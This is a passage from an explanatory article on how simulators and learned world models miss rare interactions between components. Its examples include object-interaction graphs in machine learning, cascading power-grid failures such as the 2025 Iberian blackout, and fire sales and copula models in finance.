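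Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in three settings. The first was a version of the game Pong with four objects (the ball, two paddles and the score). The second was CREATE, a two-dimensional physics simulation with balls, a wall, a ladder and a cannon. The third used traffic recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, with about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines per scene. The task there was to predict one vehicle's path over nine seconds. SPARTAN's prediction errors were similar to or lower than those of an ordinary transformer, and its graphs were much more accurate. In CREATE, its graphs differed from the true graph by 1.2 links on average, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary transformer and 8.8 for a model with one fixed graph. For traffic, the researchers could compare the graphs only with human judgements, which they acknowledge are subjective.

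SPARTAN's objective has a real advantage for rare couplings. Suppose a coupling is active on a fraction p of steps, and including it reduces the prediction error by g on each of them. Switching on one direct route in just those states adds p to the average number of routes and removes pg from the average error. The objective therefore favours the link whenever

λpg > p, or λg > 1

The frequency p cancels out, so the same standard applies to rare and common couplings, unlike in a fixed graph with a threshold on the average.

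The network still has to learn when to switch the link on, and it may have only one or two examples. On every other step, training pushes the network to keep the link off. Whether the link comes on in the rare state then depends on how well the network can distinguish that state from ordinary ones. The error target does little to prevent the link from being dropped. If p is one in a million and g is 10, leaving out the link raises the average error by 0.00001, which a slight improvement elsewhere can offset.

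FIOC-WM builds its changing graph into a model that learns from images. A pretrained vision network first processes each image, and a second network divides the result into objects. The model then separates each object's fixed properties c, such as colour and shape, from its changing ones d, such as position and velocity. It predicts the changing properties as

dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

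plus random noise. The sum includes only the objects that the current graph links to object i. If the graph omits a link, that object's direct influence on i is exactly zero.

The researchers tried three ways of learning the graph. The first estimates the probability of each link from the states of the two objects, the second is the mutual information test, and the third chooses the whole graph from a learned codebook of 8 to 16 types. Five objects have 20 possible directed links, which gives about a million possible graphs, and a codebook of 16 can't hold most of them. A pattern of interactions that occurs once in a million steps is unlikely to get its own entry.

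The tests of FIOC-WM covered five simulated environments, from moving coloured shapes to robot arms in kitchens. Modelling interactions clearly helped. On one set of household tasks, the robot succeeded 81 percent of the time with the learned graph and 63 percent when every object was always linked to every other. But the graphs became less accurate as scenes became more crowded. For the best of the three methods on large scenes, the normalised graph error rose from 0.09 with three moving shapes to 0.27 with nine.

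Learned graphs can include false links as well as omit real ones. *Causal Process Models* (2025) evaluates a state-dependent graph in a world of three objects where heavier ones can push lighter ones. The model identified links more precisely on steps with a push than over all steps, because it often predicted interactions when there were none. A model like this could overestimate joint failures. Scoring the interaction steps separately, as this study did, helps reveal both kinds of error. An average over all steps would hardly change if a model missed a link that appears once in a million steps.

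### A better score from missing more

*Modeling What Changes* shows that even common interactions can have little effect on an average score. In its experiments, a simulated robot pushes one or more boxes on a table that holds three, five or eight. A part of the model called the "gate" predicts which boxes will move. If the gate is off for a box, the model predicts that the box will stay exactly where it is.

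The gated model beat the monolithic one overall mainly because the monolithic model kept predicting movement for boxes that should have stayed still. With three boxes, the combined distance and rotation error on stationary boxes was 0.211 for the monolithic model and 0.001 for the gated model. For boxes that moved, the gated model's small advantage over a forecast of no movement shrank as the number of boxes grew.

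| Number of boxes | Gated model's error on moving boxes | Error from predicting no movement | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.348 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.426 | 0.446 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.466 | 0.470 | 1% |

These figures come from a single training run. Telling the model which boxes would move didn't reduce its error on them. It usually predicted that an interaction would happen but predicted its effect poorly. The equivalent error in a safety model would be a link with the wrong strength.

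The researchers also varied a penalty on how often the gate switches on. Without the penalty, the gate missed 19 percent of the moving boxes. At the highest setting it missed 30 percent, yet the average error fell slightly, from 0.146 to 0.143. Choosing the setting by average error would have selected the model that missed the most interactions. This sweep also used a single run, and the change in average error is small compared with the increase in missed movements.

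The researchers had already discarded steps without substantial motion, which raised the share of interactions in the dataset. In an unfiltered log, stationary boxes would dominate the average even more.

The model did worse when a planning algorithm used it to choose the robot's actions. The planner moved the target box to its goal in every trial with a perfect simulator, but in none with the first version of the gated model. The planner considered states unlike those in the training data, and in those states the gate stayed off, so the model predicted that pushing a box would do nothing. The researchers then added information about contact and trained on more varied data. The success rate rose to 23 percent, which was not significantly better than the 15 percent for random actions.

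### What toy robots can show about catastrophes

Simulated robots are useful for studying missing links because the researcher knows the true equations. Pandaram and colleagues could count every influence, and the box-pushing study could separate errors on moving boxes from errors on stationary ones, which nobody can do for a national economy. The experiments show that sparsity penalties and average scores can hide poor predictions of interactions, even when the interactions are simple and the data contain thousands of them.

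The tests described here don't show how badly a simulator of a real system would understate a catastrophe. None includes a coupling that switches on once in a million steps, although a researcher could plant one. The systems are also small. The survey *Graph World Models* (2026) notes that object-based interaction models mainly cover a few discrete objects. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), explains that modelling every pair becomes computationally demanding as objects are added. Eight boxes form 28 pairs, while 10,000 components form about 50 million.

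*World Models* adds that these methods assume the environment divides cleanly into separate objects. This is reasonable for boxes on a table but less obviously so for a financial crisis, where the relevant component might be a shared belief or an unrecorded source of funding. Boxes also interact by touching, so a model can use distance as a clue to which ones interact, but a blackout or a market crash can connect parts that are far apart.

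The toy problems may be too easy because every collision between boxes follows the same laws, so a model can apply what it learns from one pair to another. The gated box model uses the same networks for every box, and when the researchers changed the number of boxes without retraining, it kept 99.4 percent of its score for detecting movement. A rare coupling in a power grid or an ecosystem may not resemble any common coupling that a model could learn from.

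### Remedies and what they require

The most direct remedy is to give interactions more weight during training. The gated box model uses a weighted loss so that stationary boxes don't dominate the gate's training. In general, if an event has probability p and the modeller multiplies its loss by w, the prediction that minimises the average log-loss becomes

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If p is one in a million and w is a million, q is about 0.5. The model now accounts for the event but greatly overstates its probability. The modeller can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by w, and must do so to get a joint failure probability. If the log contains no examples of the event, weighting has no effect. If it contains one, half of the training signal comes from a single row, including any accidental details of that day.

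Oversampling repeats the interaction steps or discards uneventful ones. Repeating a step 1,000 times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of 1,000, so oversampling has the same limits as weighting. Someone also has to identify the interaction steps. The simulator in the box study recorded exactly which boxes had moved, but the pumps' failure records have no such labels.

Researchers can also search for new examples. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Wang and colleagues reward their exploring robot for finding transitions that a monolithic model predicts better than the pruned one, since these suggest that the pruned model is missing a link. Chuck and colleagues train agents to cause interactions, first by controlling the paddle in Breakout and then by using it to control the ball. The choice of actions matters a lot. Training FIOC-WM's world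 model on random actions instead of a trained robot's actions reduced success on the household tasks from 81 to 64 percent. These methods work only if the agent can reach the dangerous state without causing unacceptable harm. A simulated robot can fall over as often as necessary, but a grid operator can't cause blackouts to collect data.

State-dependent graphs can represent a rare coupling without penalising it for being rare, as SPARTAN's objective shows. A modeller can do the same by hand with Boyen and Koller's switch variable. Either the data must include examples from which to learn when the link switches on, or the modeller must already know.

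Sharing one interaction model among many pairs of components reduces the number of examples needed for each pair. A network that has seen many collisions can predict the first collision between two particular boxes. This is probably the most promising approach for couplings that are rare only because the two components seldom meet. But the modeller has to know that the new pair follows the same rules as the old ones. Data on collisions, for example, can't show how a heatwave affects pumps. The FIOC-WM paper says that its interaction models mainly generalise to familiar categories of object.

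An engineer can also add a link based on physical laws or accidents at other sites, even if the local log contains no examples of it. In that case, the log can't correct a wrong estimate of the link's strength.

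## Power grids: how one outage reaches distant lines

Power grids are a good place to study rare strong couplings. Engineers know the physical laws that connect the lines, so they can simulate millions of failures that have never happened. Utilities keep detailed records of real outages, and expert panels reconstruct large blackouts almost second by second.

### How an outage spreads

Electricity flowing from a power station to a city divides among all the available paths, in proportions that follow from Kirchhoff's laws, the basic equations of electric circuits. When a line goes out of service, its power moves at once to the other paths, some of which may be hundreds of kilometres away.

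If line i fails, the new flow on line j is approximately

fⱼ′ = fⱼ + dᵢⱼ fᵢ

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the flows before the failure, and dᵢⱼ is the share of line i's flow that moves to line j. If the new flow is above line j's limit, the line heats up. It may then sag into a tree and short-circuit, or it may be disconnected by a protection relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when a reading crosses a set threshold. The flows then shift again, and more lines may overload.

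The share dᵢⱼ stays the same as long as the grid's layout does, much like the heat flows in Simon's building. The coupling is intermittent because of the limit. Losing line i warms line j only a little if j is half empty, but can disconnect it if j is near its limit.

Failures can therefore skip a line's neighbours. In the blackout of the western United States on 2 July 1996, the sequence of failures jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) includes a map of the sequence. A simulator that let failures spread only between adjoining lines could not reproduce these jumps.

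### The n-1 rule

Grid operators protect against cascades with the n-1 rule, which requires a grid of n components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. The rule doesn't cover the loss of two at once.

Suppose three identical lines carry power to a city, and each can carry 100 MW. The table shows the load on each surviving line.

| Power to the city | All three lines working | After one outage | After two outages |
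|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 30 MW | 45 MW | 90 MW |
| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | 180 MW (overload) |
| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW (overload) | 240 MW (overload) |

At 180 MW, the grid passes the n-1 test, meaning it can lose any one line without overloading the others, but losing two of the three lines overloads the third. An analyst who switched off one line at a time would therefore find no coupling between any of them. At 90 MW, the third line does not overload when the other two are lost.

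Hines and colleagues simulated the loss of every possible pair of branches (lines and transformers) in a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak. The model has 2,896 branches and passes the n-1 test. Of the 4,191,960 pairs, only 3,170 caused any further outage, or about one in 1,300. Testing every pair took about 1,450 times as many simulations as testing single outages would, and testing every set of three would take about 4 billion simulations.

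Only one pair in 1,300 is dangerous, but a large grid has many chances to lose a pair. If each branch failed independently about once a year, the rate that Hines and colleagues assume in another part of their study, some pair would fail within the same hour more than once a day on average. One of the 3,170 dangerous pairs would do so about once every three years. The true rate could be lower, because the grid isn't always at its winter peak and operators can adjust flows after the first outage.

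The rate could also be higher, because real outages often share a cause. On 24 July 2021, a wildfire in southern France broke out near two parallel lines that form a key link to Spain. According to *CE SA Separation on 24 July 2021*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, nobody had told the French operator about the fire, so the operator didn't include the danger in its n-1 assessment. The Iberian Peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid that day.

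### Influence graphs

Hines and colleagues also used their simulated cascades to draw a new map of the grid, which they call an influence graph. It connects two lines if one tends to fail just before the other, whether or not the lines meet.

They first divided each cascade into generations, placing outages at least 30 seconds apart in different generations. They then estimated two quantities for each line i. The first, λᵢ, is the average number of outages that its failure causes in the next generation. The second, gᵢⱼ, is the share of those outages that fall on line j. If the number of outages follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the failure of i leads to the failure of j is

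hᵢⱼ = 1 − exp(−λᵢ gᵢⱼ)

In an example with nine lines, one line had a λ of 3.78, while the others were all below 1. If a quarter of the outages that line causes fall on another line, the second line fails 61 percent of the time.

The influence graph of the Polish model looks very different from its wiring map. Most branches caused no further outages, but a few caused many. Once a cascade had started, each outage led on average to 0.92 more in the next generation. At that rate, a simple branching process, where each outage independently causes others, would produce an average total of 12.5 outages, including the first.

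This graph is useful for deciding what to repair. Hines and colleagues doubled the limits of the ten lines that ranked highest in it, then reran all the pairs. The probability of a cascade with 50 or more outages fell by 94 percent. For the 614 pairs that had caused the worst cascades, the average loss of supply fell from 5,910 to 1,324 MW. Upgrading ten lines chosen by a conventional ranking reduced it only to 3,682 MW.

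An influence graph is itself a modular model, and it simplifies the interactions between failures. If two lines fail together and three more follow, the method attributes 1.5 outages to each of the first two, even if neither would have caused any alone. It also treats simultaneous outages as spreading independently. The graph reproduced the sizes of most simulated cascades well, but not the frequency of the longest ones.

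*A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (Zhou, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) replaced the simulations with fourteen years of public outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US utility. It also treated each set of lines that failed together as a separate state. If lines 1 and 3 fail in the same minute, the model estimates what follows that pair, so it no longer has to estimate how much each line contributed to later failures. The model matched the recorded frequencies of small, medium and large cascades.

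Records of real outages include failures caused by mechanisms that a simulator leaves out. Zhou and colleagues list redistributed power, automatic emergency schemes and bad weather among the reasons distant lines fail one after another. But as with the pumps, a table of failures can't show which one caused a given failure. A link in this graph may mean that one line overloaded the other, or that the same storm hit both.

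The records also contain few long cascades, so Zhou and colleagues had to pool data from the later generations. Their model, like the earlier one, predicts the next outages from only the most recent generation. In the three-line example at 180 MW, suppose line 1 fails and line 2 fails a few minutes later. Line 3 is overloaded because both are out, but the model uses only the loss of line 2 to predict what happens next.

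### Groups of lines that fail together

A simulator can have the right failure probability for every line and still badly underestimate how much the size of cascades varies. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter demonstrated this with the Texas grid in *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017). They simulated 5,000 cascades for each of 24 snapshots of the grid, which covered high and low demand in each season of three years. Every cascade began with the removal of randomly chosen lines, after which the simulator repeatedly recalculated the flows and removed lines that overheated.

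If lines failed independently, the variance of the number of failures would be the sum of p(1 − p) over all lines, where p is each line's failure probability. The actual variance was higher in every snapshot, by between 18 percent and nearly 3,900 percent.

The excess comes from groups of lines that tend to fail together, which Yang and colleagues call co-susceptible. They measure this tendency in a group of m lines with

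γ = (N − N₀) / (m − N₀)

N is the average number of lines in the group that fail when at least one does, and N₀ is what that average would be if the lines failed independently. The measure is 0 for independent lines and 1 if the whole group always fails together. A group of ten with N = 7 and N₀ = 1 scores 0.67. The researchers found 171 such groups across the 24 snapshots. Fewer lines generally belonged to these groups when demand was low.

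They then built a simpler, modular model whose components were groups of lines. It kept the correlations within each group and set those between groups to zero. Its cascade sizes passed a statistical comparison with the simulator's in 21 of the 24 snapshots. All three failures were in high-load snapshots, and the fit generally worsened as the load increased.

Even the 21 passes provide limited reassurance about rare events. The comparison measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with samples of this size it detects only gaps of about 3 percentage points or more. A model could therefore omit a type of cascade that occurs once in 100 runs and still pass.

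The method for finding groups may also miss rare common causes. It connects two lines only if their failures have a correlation above 0.4, and it ignores lines that fail at most once in the simulations. Failures of the five pumps that share a rare heatwave have a correlation of about 0.024, so the method would not connect them.

The same three researchers later studied a much larger grid, covering the United States and southern Canada, with more than 100,000 transmission lines (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017, *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*). Each simulated cascade starts with the loss of three lines. In one example, those outages led to 254 failures.

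Only a small part of the grid was vulnerable to overload. Across 46 snapshots, 10.8 percent of the links between locations ever failed from overload, and a fifth of those links accounted for about 85 percent of these failures. In Texas, an average of 48 lines, or 0.6 percent of the total, were vulnerable in each snapshot. Lines on dead-end branches almost never overloaded, because power from other paths could not be rerouted through them. Large cascades were more likely when the initial outages were close to the vulnerable lines.

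A modular simulator might capture most of the danger with a few links, but the links it needs change with the state of the grid. The sets of vulnerable lines in different snapshots overlapped more than chance would predict, but few lines were vulnerable in all of them. The definition of a vulnerable line also excludes any line that fails in fewer than about one in 2,000 simulated events.

All these simulations estimate what happens after a given set of outages. Yang and colleagues checked their cascade sizes against historical records, which supports using the simulator to compare grid conditions. But the simulations don't show how often the initial outages occur, and they can produce only the kinds of failure their builders included.

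### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in a blackout that no overload simulation would have predicted. Many lines were carrying too little power, which helped push the voltage so high that generators disconnected. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

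Bialek (2026) explains the physics in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between devices without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power. Equipment that produces it raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current. Halving the current therefore cuts the absorption by three quarters, and the voltage rises.

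The day began normally, with mild, mostly sunny weather. Wind and solar supplied about 70 percent of Spain's generation, much of it in the south-west. Only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage control, and few of them were in that region. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so the other stations could do little to control voltage there. Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

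The voltage had varied significantly since 10:30, according to ENTSO-E. In the half hour before the blackout, voltage, frequency and power also oscillated during two periods. The first oscillation began at 12:03, repeated about 0.63 times a second and stayed within Iberia. Bialek attributes it to the controls of a single renewable plant. The second began at 12:19 and repeated about 0.21 times a second, as generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern engineers already knew well.

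The operators followed a protocol that the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed on, and it successfully damped the oscillations. But three of the measures also raised the voltage:

- They reconnected ten transmission lines, which took power off other lines and so reduced the reactive power that those lines absorbed.
- They reduced exports to France, which lowered the flows across Spain.
- They disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The voltage had dipped during the oscillations, and raising it improved the damping.

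At 12:32:00, the Iberian grid looked safe. The voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV and there were no notable oscillations, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The grid then collapsed in 84 seconds. The table combines the timelines from ENTSO-E and Bialek.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units totalling 208 MW disconnected. Net demand on local grids rose by about 317 MW. |
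| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems started cutting off consumers. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected. |
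| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected, completing the blackout. |

Each disconnection raised the voltage because the lines carried less power and so absorbed less reactive power, and because the plant itself stopped absorbing reactive power. The higher voltage then disconnected more plants. Losing one solar farm has almost no effect on whether another stays connected at ordinary voltages, but it can trip another when the voltage is close to the disconnection threshold.

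Spain had very little room below that threshold. Its operators could run the 400 kV network at up to 435 kV, and some generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, as Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* explains. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV, and its larger renewable plants helped control voltage. No Portuguese generators disconnected until the last few seconds.

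The automatic defences were designed for shortages of generation, when the grid's frequency drops and cutting off some consumers restores the balance. But cutting off consumers also lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, so the cuts raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that the blackout would have happened even without them.

### What the planners had studied

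Planners had used day-ahead and real-time simulations to prepare for both oscillations and high voltage, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from a US research institute. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says it also calculated each day, from expected demand, the minimum conventional generation needed for voltage control.

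The main gap was in how the oscillations interacted with voltage stability, which Bialek calls "unexpected". Red Eléctrica (2025) acknowledges that the automatic defences also worked as planned but couldn't isolate an incident of this kind, and ENTSO-E recommends updating them to handle fast voltage changes.

The physical links were all already known, however. Engineers have long known that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, and *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, argues that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". There had also been warnings, with EPRI's review describing persistent overvoltage and frequent disconnections in Spain. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, and Spain's competition regulator is investigating both the grid operator and large generating companies,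 so accounts from either side need some caution.

A simulator with all the right links could still have failed because its numbers were wrong. Several conventional plants absorbed less than 75 percent of the reactive power the operator requested. Many protection relays had settings that differed from the requirements. Measured transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, by which time the three main disconnections had removed 2,010 MW. A simulator that used only those voltages and the official limit would have predicted none of these disconnections.

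Researchers have since reproduced the mechanism. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a method for predicting which plants a disturbance will disconnect. In a test on a model grid with 2,000 connection points, the method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the time the relays take to act. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Existing equations can therefore represent this kind of blackout, at least when the modeller knows to include the relays and has realistic settings for them.

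Investigating one blackout can establish how a coupling works, but not how often to expect one. Incident statistics might not help much either. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026), a blog post, reproduces part of the final report explaining that the earlier oscillations met none of the official incident criteria. The voltage surge in Spain didn't count as a voltage violation either, because it stayed above the limit for 16 seconds and the criterion requires more than 30. A modeller who learned only from classified incidents would have no example of the oscillations or the surge until the grid had collapsed.

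### What rooftop solar hid

According to pv magazine, local grid companies had no actual production data from generators smaller than 1 MW, most of them rooftop solar panels. When a household's panels disconnect, the house draws more power from the grid. An operator who sees only the total cannot distinguish this from an increase in consumption, such as someone turning on an oven.

This is why the 317 MW rise in net demand is hard to interpret. Some of it probably came from small solar units disconnecting, and some from appliances that draw more power at higher voltage. Both increase the flow from the transmission network to local grids. ENTSO-E found that this reduced the load on some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again. Rooftop panels were therefore part of the feedback, even though each was too small for an operator to monitor.

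A factored world model trained on the operators' data would have had no variable for how many rooftop panels were connected. It could have learned that demand sometimes rises with voltage, but that relationship might change sharply at the voltage where thousands of solar inverters switch off. (An inverter converts a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current.) Inverters with similar thresholds can switch off almost together, so their combined effect can be large even though each one is small.

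Missing data also limited the investigation. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered combined figures, but several owners of generating units said they had no fault records, and the panel couldn't determine why some units had disconnected. According to Digital Substation, there were too few high-speed measuring devices to reconstruct all the oscillations before the blackout. Nobody can fully specify the links needed to simulate that morning, even after one of the most thorough investigations of any blackout.

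## Finance: how separate portfolios come to move together

Two investment funds that never deal with each other can still be coupled if they hold the same asset, because one fund's sales lower the value of the other's holdings. The effect is usually small, but it becomes large when the second fund has borrowed heavily and the fall in price forces it to sell too.

### Two funds and one bond

A fund's leverage is its assets divided by its equity, which is the money left for investors after it repays its debts. Lenders usually limit leverage. Suppose Fund B owns £100 million of a corporate bond, paid for with £80 million of debt and £20 million of equity. Its leverage is 5, the most its lender allows.

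Fund A owns the same bond and has no debt, but it loses money on an unrelated bet on oil. It then receives a margin call, a demand for more cash as security, and sells £20 million of the bond to pay it. If every £10 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent, the following happens:

1. Fund A's sale lowers the price by 2 percent. Fund B's bonds are now worth £98 million and its equity is £18 million, so its leverage is 5.4.
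2. Fund B sells £8 million of bonds and repays debt to return to the limit. This lowers the price by another 0.8 percent.
3. That fall raises Fund B's leverage above 5 again, so it sells another £2.9 million, and so on in shrinking rounds.

Economists call this a fire sale and say the two funds have overlapping portfolios. The outcome depends heavily on Fund B's debt and on how easily the market absorbs sales.

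| Fund B's debt | Price fall per £10 million sold | Fund B's forced sales | Total price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million | 1% | None | 2% |
| £80 million | 1% | £12 million | 3.2% |
| £60 million | 3% | None | 6% |
| £80 million | 3% | £61 million | 22% |

In the last case, Fund B loses about three quarters of its equity because of another fund's mistake in the oil market. Fund B's trading records might contain no warning, since Fund A's earlier sales never forced it to do anything. The leverage limit works much like the flow limit on a power line.

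A modular simulator can represent this coupling if it treats the bond's price as a component that responds to both funds' sales. If the simulator takes the price as an outside input, as a risk model for a single fund often does, Fund A's sale can't affect Fund B in the simulation.

### August 2007

Quantitative equity funds, or quant funds, choose shares using statistical models. Many of them buy shares that their models rate as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the cheap shares and buys back the expensive ones, which causes losses for every fund with similar positions. The sales and purchases may roughly cancel out in a broad market index, so a simulator that connects funds only through the index could miss the effect.

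In August 2007, several of these funds lost large sums within days. Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* cites press reports of losses between 5 and 30 percent for the month to date at some of the most consistently profitable quant funds in history. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, the probability of a single fall that large is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, so a faulty model is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

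Khandani and Lo suspect that one or more large portfolios had to sell quickly, perhaps after a margin call, and that this hurt other funds with similar holdings. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) use simulations to date the selling to 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and 6 August, from the opening of trading until 1 pm. From 8 August, market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew some of their capital. In the two-fund example, this is like £10 million of sales lowering the price by 3 percent instead of 1 percent.

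The evidence for this account is indirect. Khandani and Lo inferred the sales from the returns of simulated trading strategies and from market transactions, and they call their conclusions conjectures. A fire sale explains why the strategies recovered part of their losses on 10 August, which bad news about the companies would not.

### The gilt crisis of 2022

The fire sale of UK government bonds, or gilts, in September 2022 is better documented. Many British pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowing and derivatives to hold more gilts than the schemes could buy outright. The schemes did this to reduce risk because when interest rates fall, the pensions they owe rise in value and so do their gilts.

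The borrowing made the funds vulnerable to a sudden rise in rates. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of long-dated gilts and has borrowed £60 million. A one-point rise in long-term interest rates could lower the value of those gilts by about 20 percent. The fund's equity would halve from £40 million to £20 million, and its leverage would rise from 2.5 to 4.

On 23 September 2022, the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt prices fell sharply. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds needed cash quickly and sold gilts to raise it, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September to stop the spiral, and eventually bought £19.3 billion. The Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* estimates that margin calls on interest rate derivatives during the episode came to about £13 billion.

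A simulator that tracked only whether pension schemes could meet their long-term obligations would probably have shown their finances improving. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of future pensions, often by more than they reduce the value of a scheme's assets. But the schemes couldn't use that improvement to pay a margin call the same afternoon.

Larger sales did much less damage in 2026. Hedge funds sold gilts heavily around the start of the Middle East conflict in late February. According to the Bank of England, their net sales were about twice those of insurers and pension funds in 2022 before the Bank intervened. But the hedge funds sold over a month, while the 2022 sales took place within a week. The weekly pace in 2022 was therefore about twice as fast, or more than three times as fast after adjusting for the gilts' sensitivity to interest rates.

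Besides the difference in speed, there were willing buyers in 2026 among asset managers, insurers and pension funds, and LDI funds held larger cash buffers than before. Margin calls on interest rate derivatives were only about £0.4 billion between 27 February and 9 March. A model fitted to the 2026 data would have plenty of examples of heavy selling and could learn that it is fairly harmless.

The coupling between two types of fund can change sign. The Bank of England cites evidence that hedge funds bought some of the gilts for sale during the 2022 crisis, which would have supported the price for LDI funds. But both types borrow against gilts, so if their lenders cut back at the same time, both might have to sell, and each one's sales would worsen the other's position.

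### Tail dependence

As with the five pumps, an ordinary correlation may say little about the days when two portfolios both collapse. Tail dependence is a more direct measure. For two returns X and Y, it is

λ = limit as u → 0 of P(Y is in its worst fraction u | X is in its worst fraction u)

If λ is 0.25, even for the most extreme losses on X there is a 25 percent chance that Y's losses are equally extreme. If λ is zero, this chance falls toward zero as the losses become more extreme.

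Risk analysts often take a modular approach, modelling each return separately and then choosing a copula to link the models. A copula converts each variable to its rank, between 0 and 1, and specifies how the ranks vary together. The Gaussian copula takes its pattern of ranks from normally distributed variables with correlation ρ.

Its tail dependence is zero whenever ρ is below 1. To see why, let X and Y be standard normal variables. If X equals x, then Y has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ², so

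P(Y ≤ x | X = x) = Φ(x √[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)])

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The tail dependence λ is twice the limit of this expression as x goes to minus infinity. The factor of two is there because either variable can be the one exactly at the threshold. The square root is positive unless ρ is 1, so the value inside Φ also goes to minus infinity and the probability goes to zero.

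With a correlation of 0.5, for example, a value of −3 for X implies an average of −1.5 for Y. Y has to fall 1.7 standard deviations below that average to match X. If X is −6, Y has to fall 3.5 standard deviations below its new average to match it. The table shows how quickly the link weakens.

| How extreme the loss on X is | Chance that Y's loss is equally extreme (Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
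| Worst 5% | 24% |
| Worst 1% | 13% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Worst one in a million | 0.4% |

Even the last figure is thousands of times higher than it would be if X and Y were independent. But other copulas with the same correlation keep X and Y strongly linked at the extremes. For a Student's t copula with four degrees of freedom, a common choice for heavy-tailed data, the chance levels off at about 25 percent.

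### Credit models before 2008

In 2000, David Li proposed using the Gaussian copula to model how defaults on different loans are correlated. Banks and credit rating agencies then used it widely for collateralised debt obligations, which pool many loans or bonds and pay investors in order of seniority. The most senior investors lose money only if a large share of the pool defaults, so the value of their investment depends mostly on the joint failure probability.

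In the standard version, borrower i defaults if

√ρ M + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ

falls below a threshold. M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both are standard normal variables. The table applies this to a pool of thousands of loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and shows the chance that more than 30 percent of them default.

| Copula | ρ | Chance that over 30% of loans default |
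|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Gaussian | 0.2 | 1 in 230 |
| Gaussian | 0.4 | 1 in 40 |
| Student's t, four degrees of freedom | 0.1 | 1 in 56 |

Switching to the Student's t copula makes mass default over 100 times as likely, although each loan's default rate and the correlation ρ stay the same. The t copula multiplies every borrower's variable by one shared random factor, so sometimes all the shocks are large at once.

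The zero tail dependence was probably not the only problem. Within the Gaussian model, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.4 has an even larger effect, and analysts had to estimate ρ mostly from years when US house prices were rising. A better copula could still have been badly wrong if its correlation was estimated from those same years. The models did link borrowers through the common cause M, but they underestimated the strength of that link in a nationwide housing slump.

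### Whether links really change in a crisis

Correlations between markets usually rise in a crisis. Forbes and Rigobon (1999) show in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* that correlations would rise even if the links between markets stayed the same, though many economists have taken the rise as evidence that those links strengthen.

Suppose market y responds to market x according to

y = 0.4x + e

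where x has a variance of 1 and the unrelated noise e has a variance of 0.84. The variance of y is then 1 and the correlation is 0.4. Now let the variance of x rise to 5. Each move in x has the same effect on y as before, but x now accounts for much more of y's movement, and the correlation rises to 0.70.

In general, if ρ is the correlation in normal conditions and δ is the proportional increase in the variance of x, the correlation that an analyst observes is

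ρ_observed = ρ √[(1 + δ) / (1 + δρ²)]

A fivefold variance means that δ is 4. Solving for ρ gives the adjustment that Forbes and Rigobon recommend:

ρ = ρ_observed / √[1 + δ(1 − ρ_observed²)]

They applied it to three crises, and defined contagion as a significant increase in correlation with the market where the crisis began.

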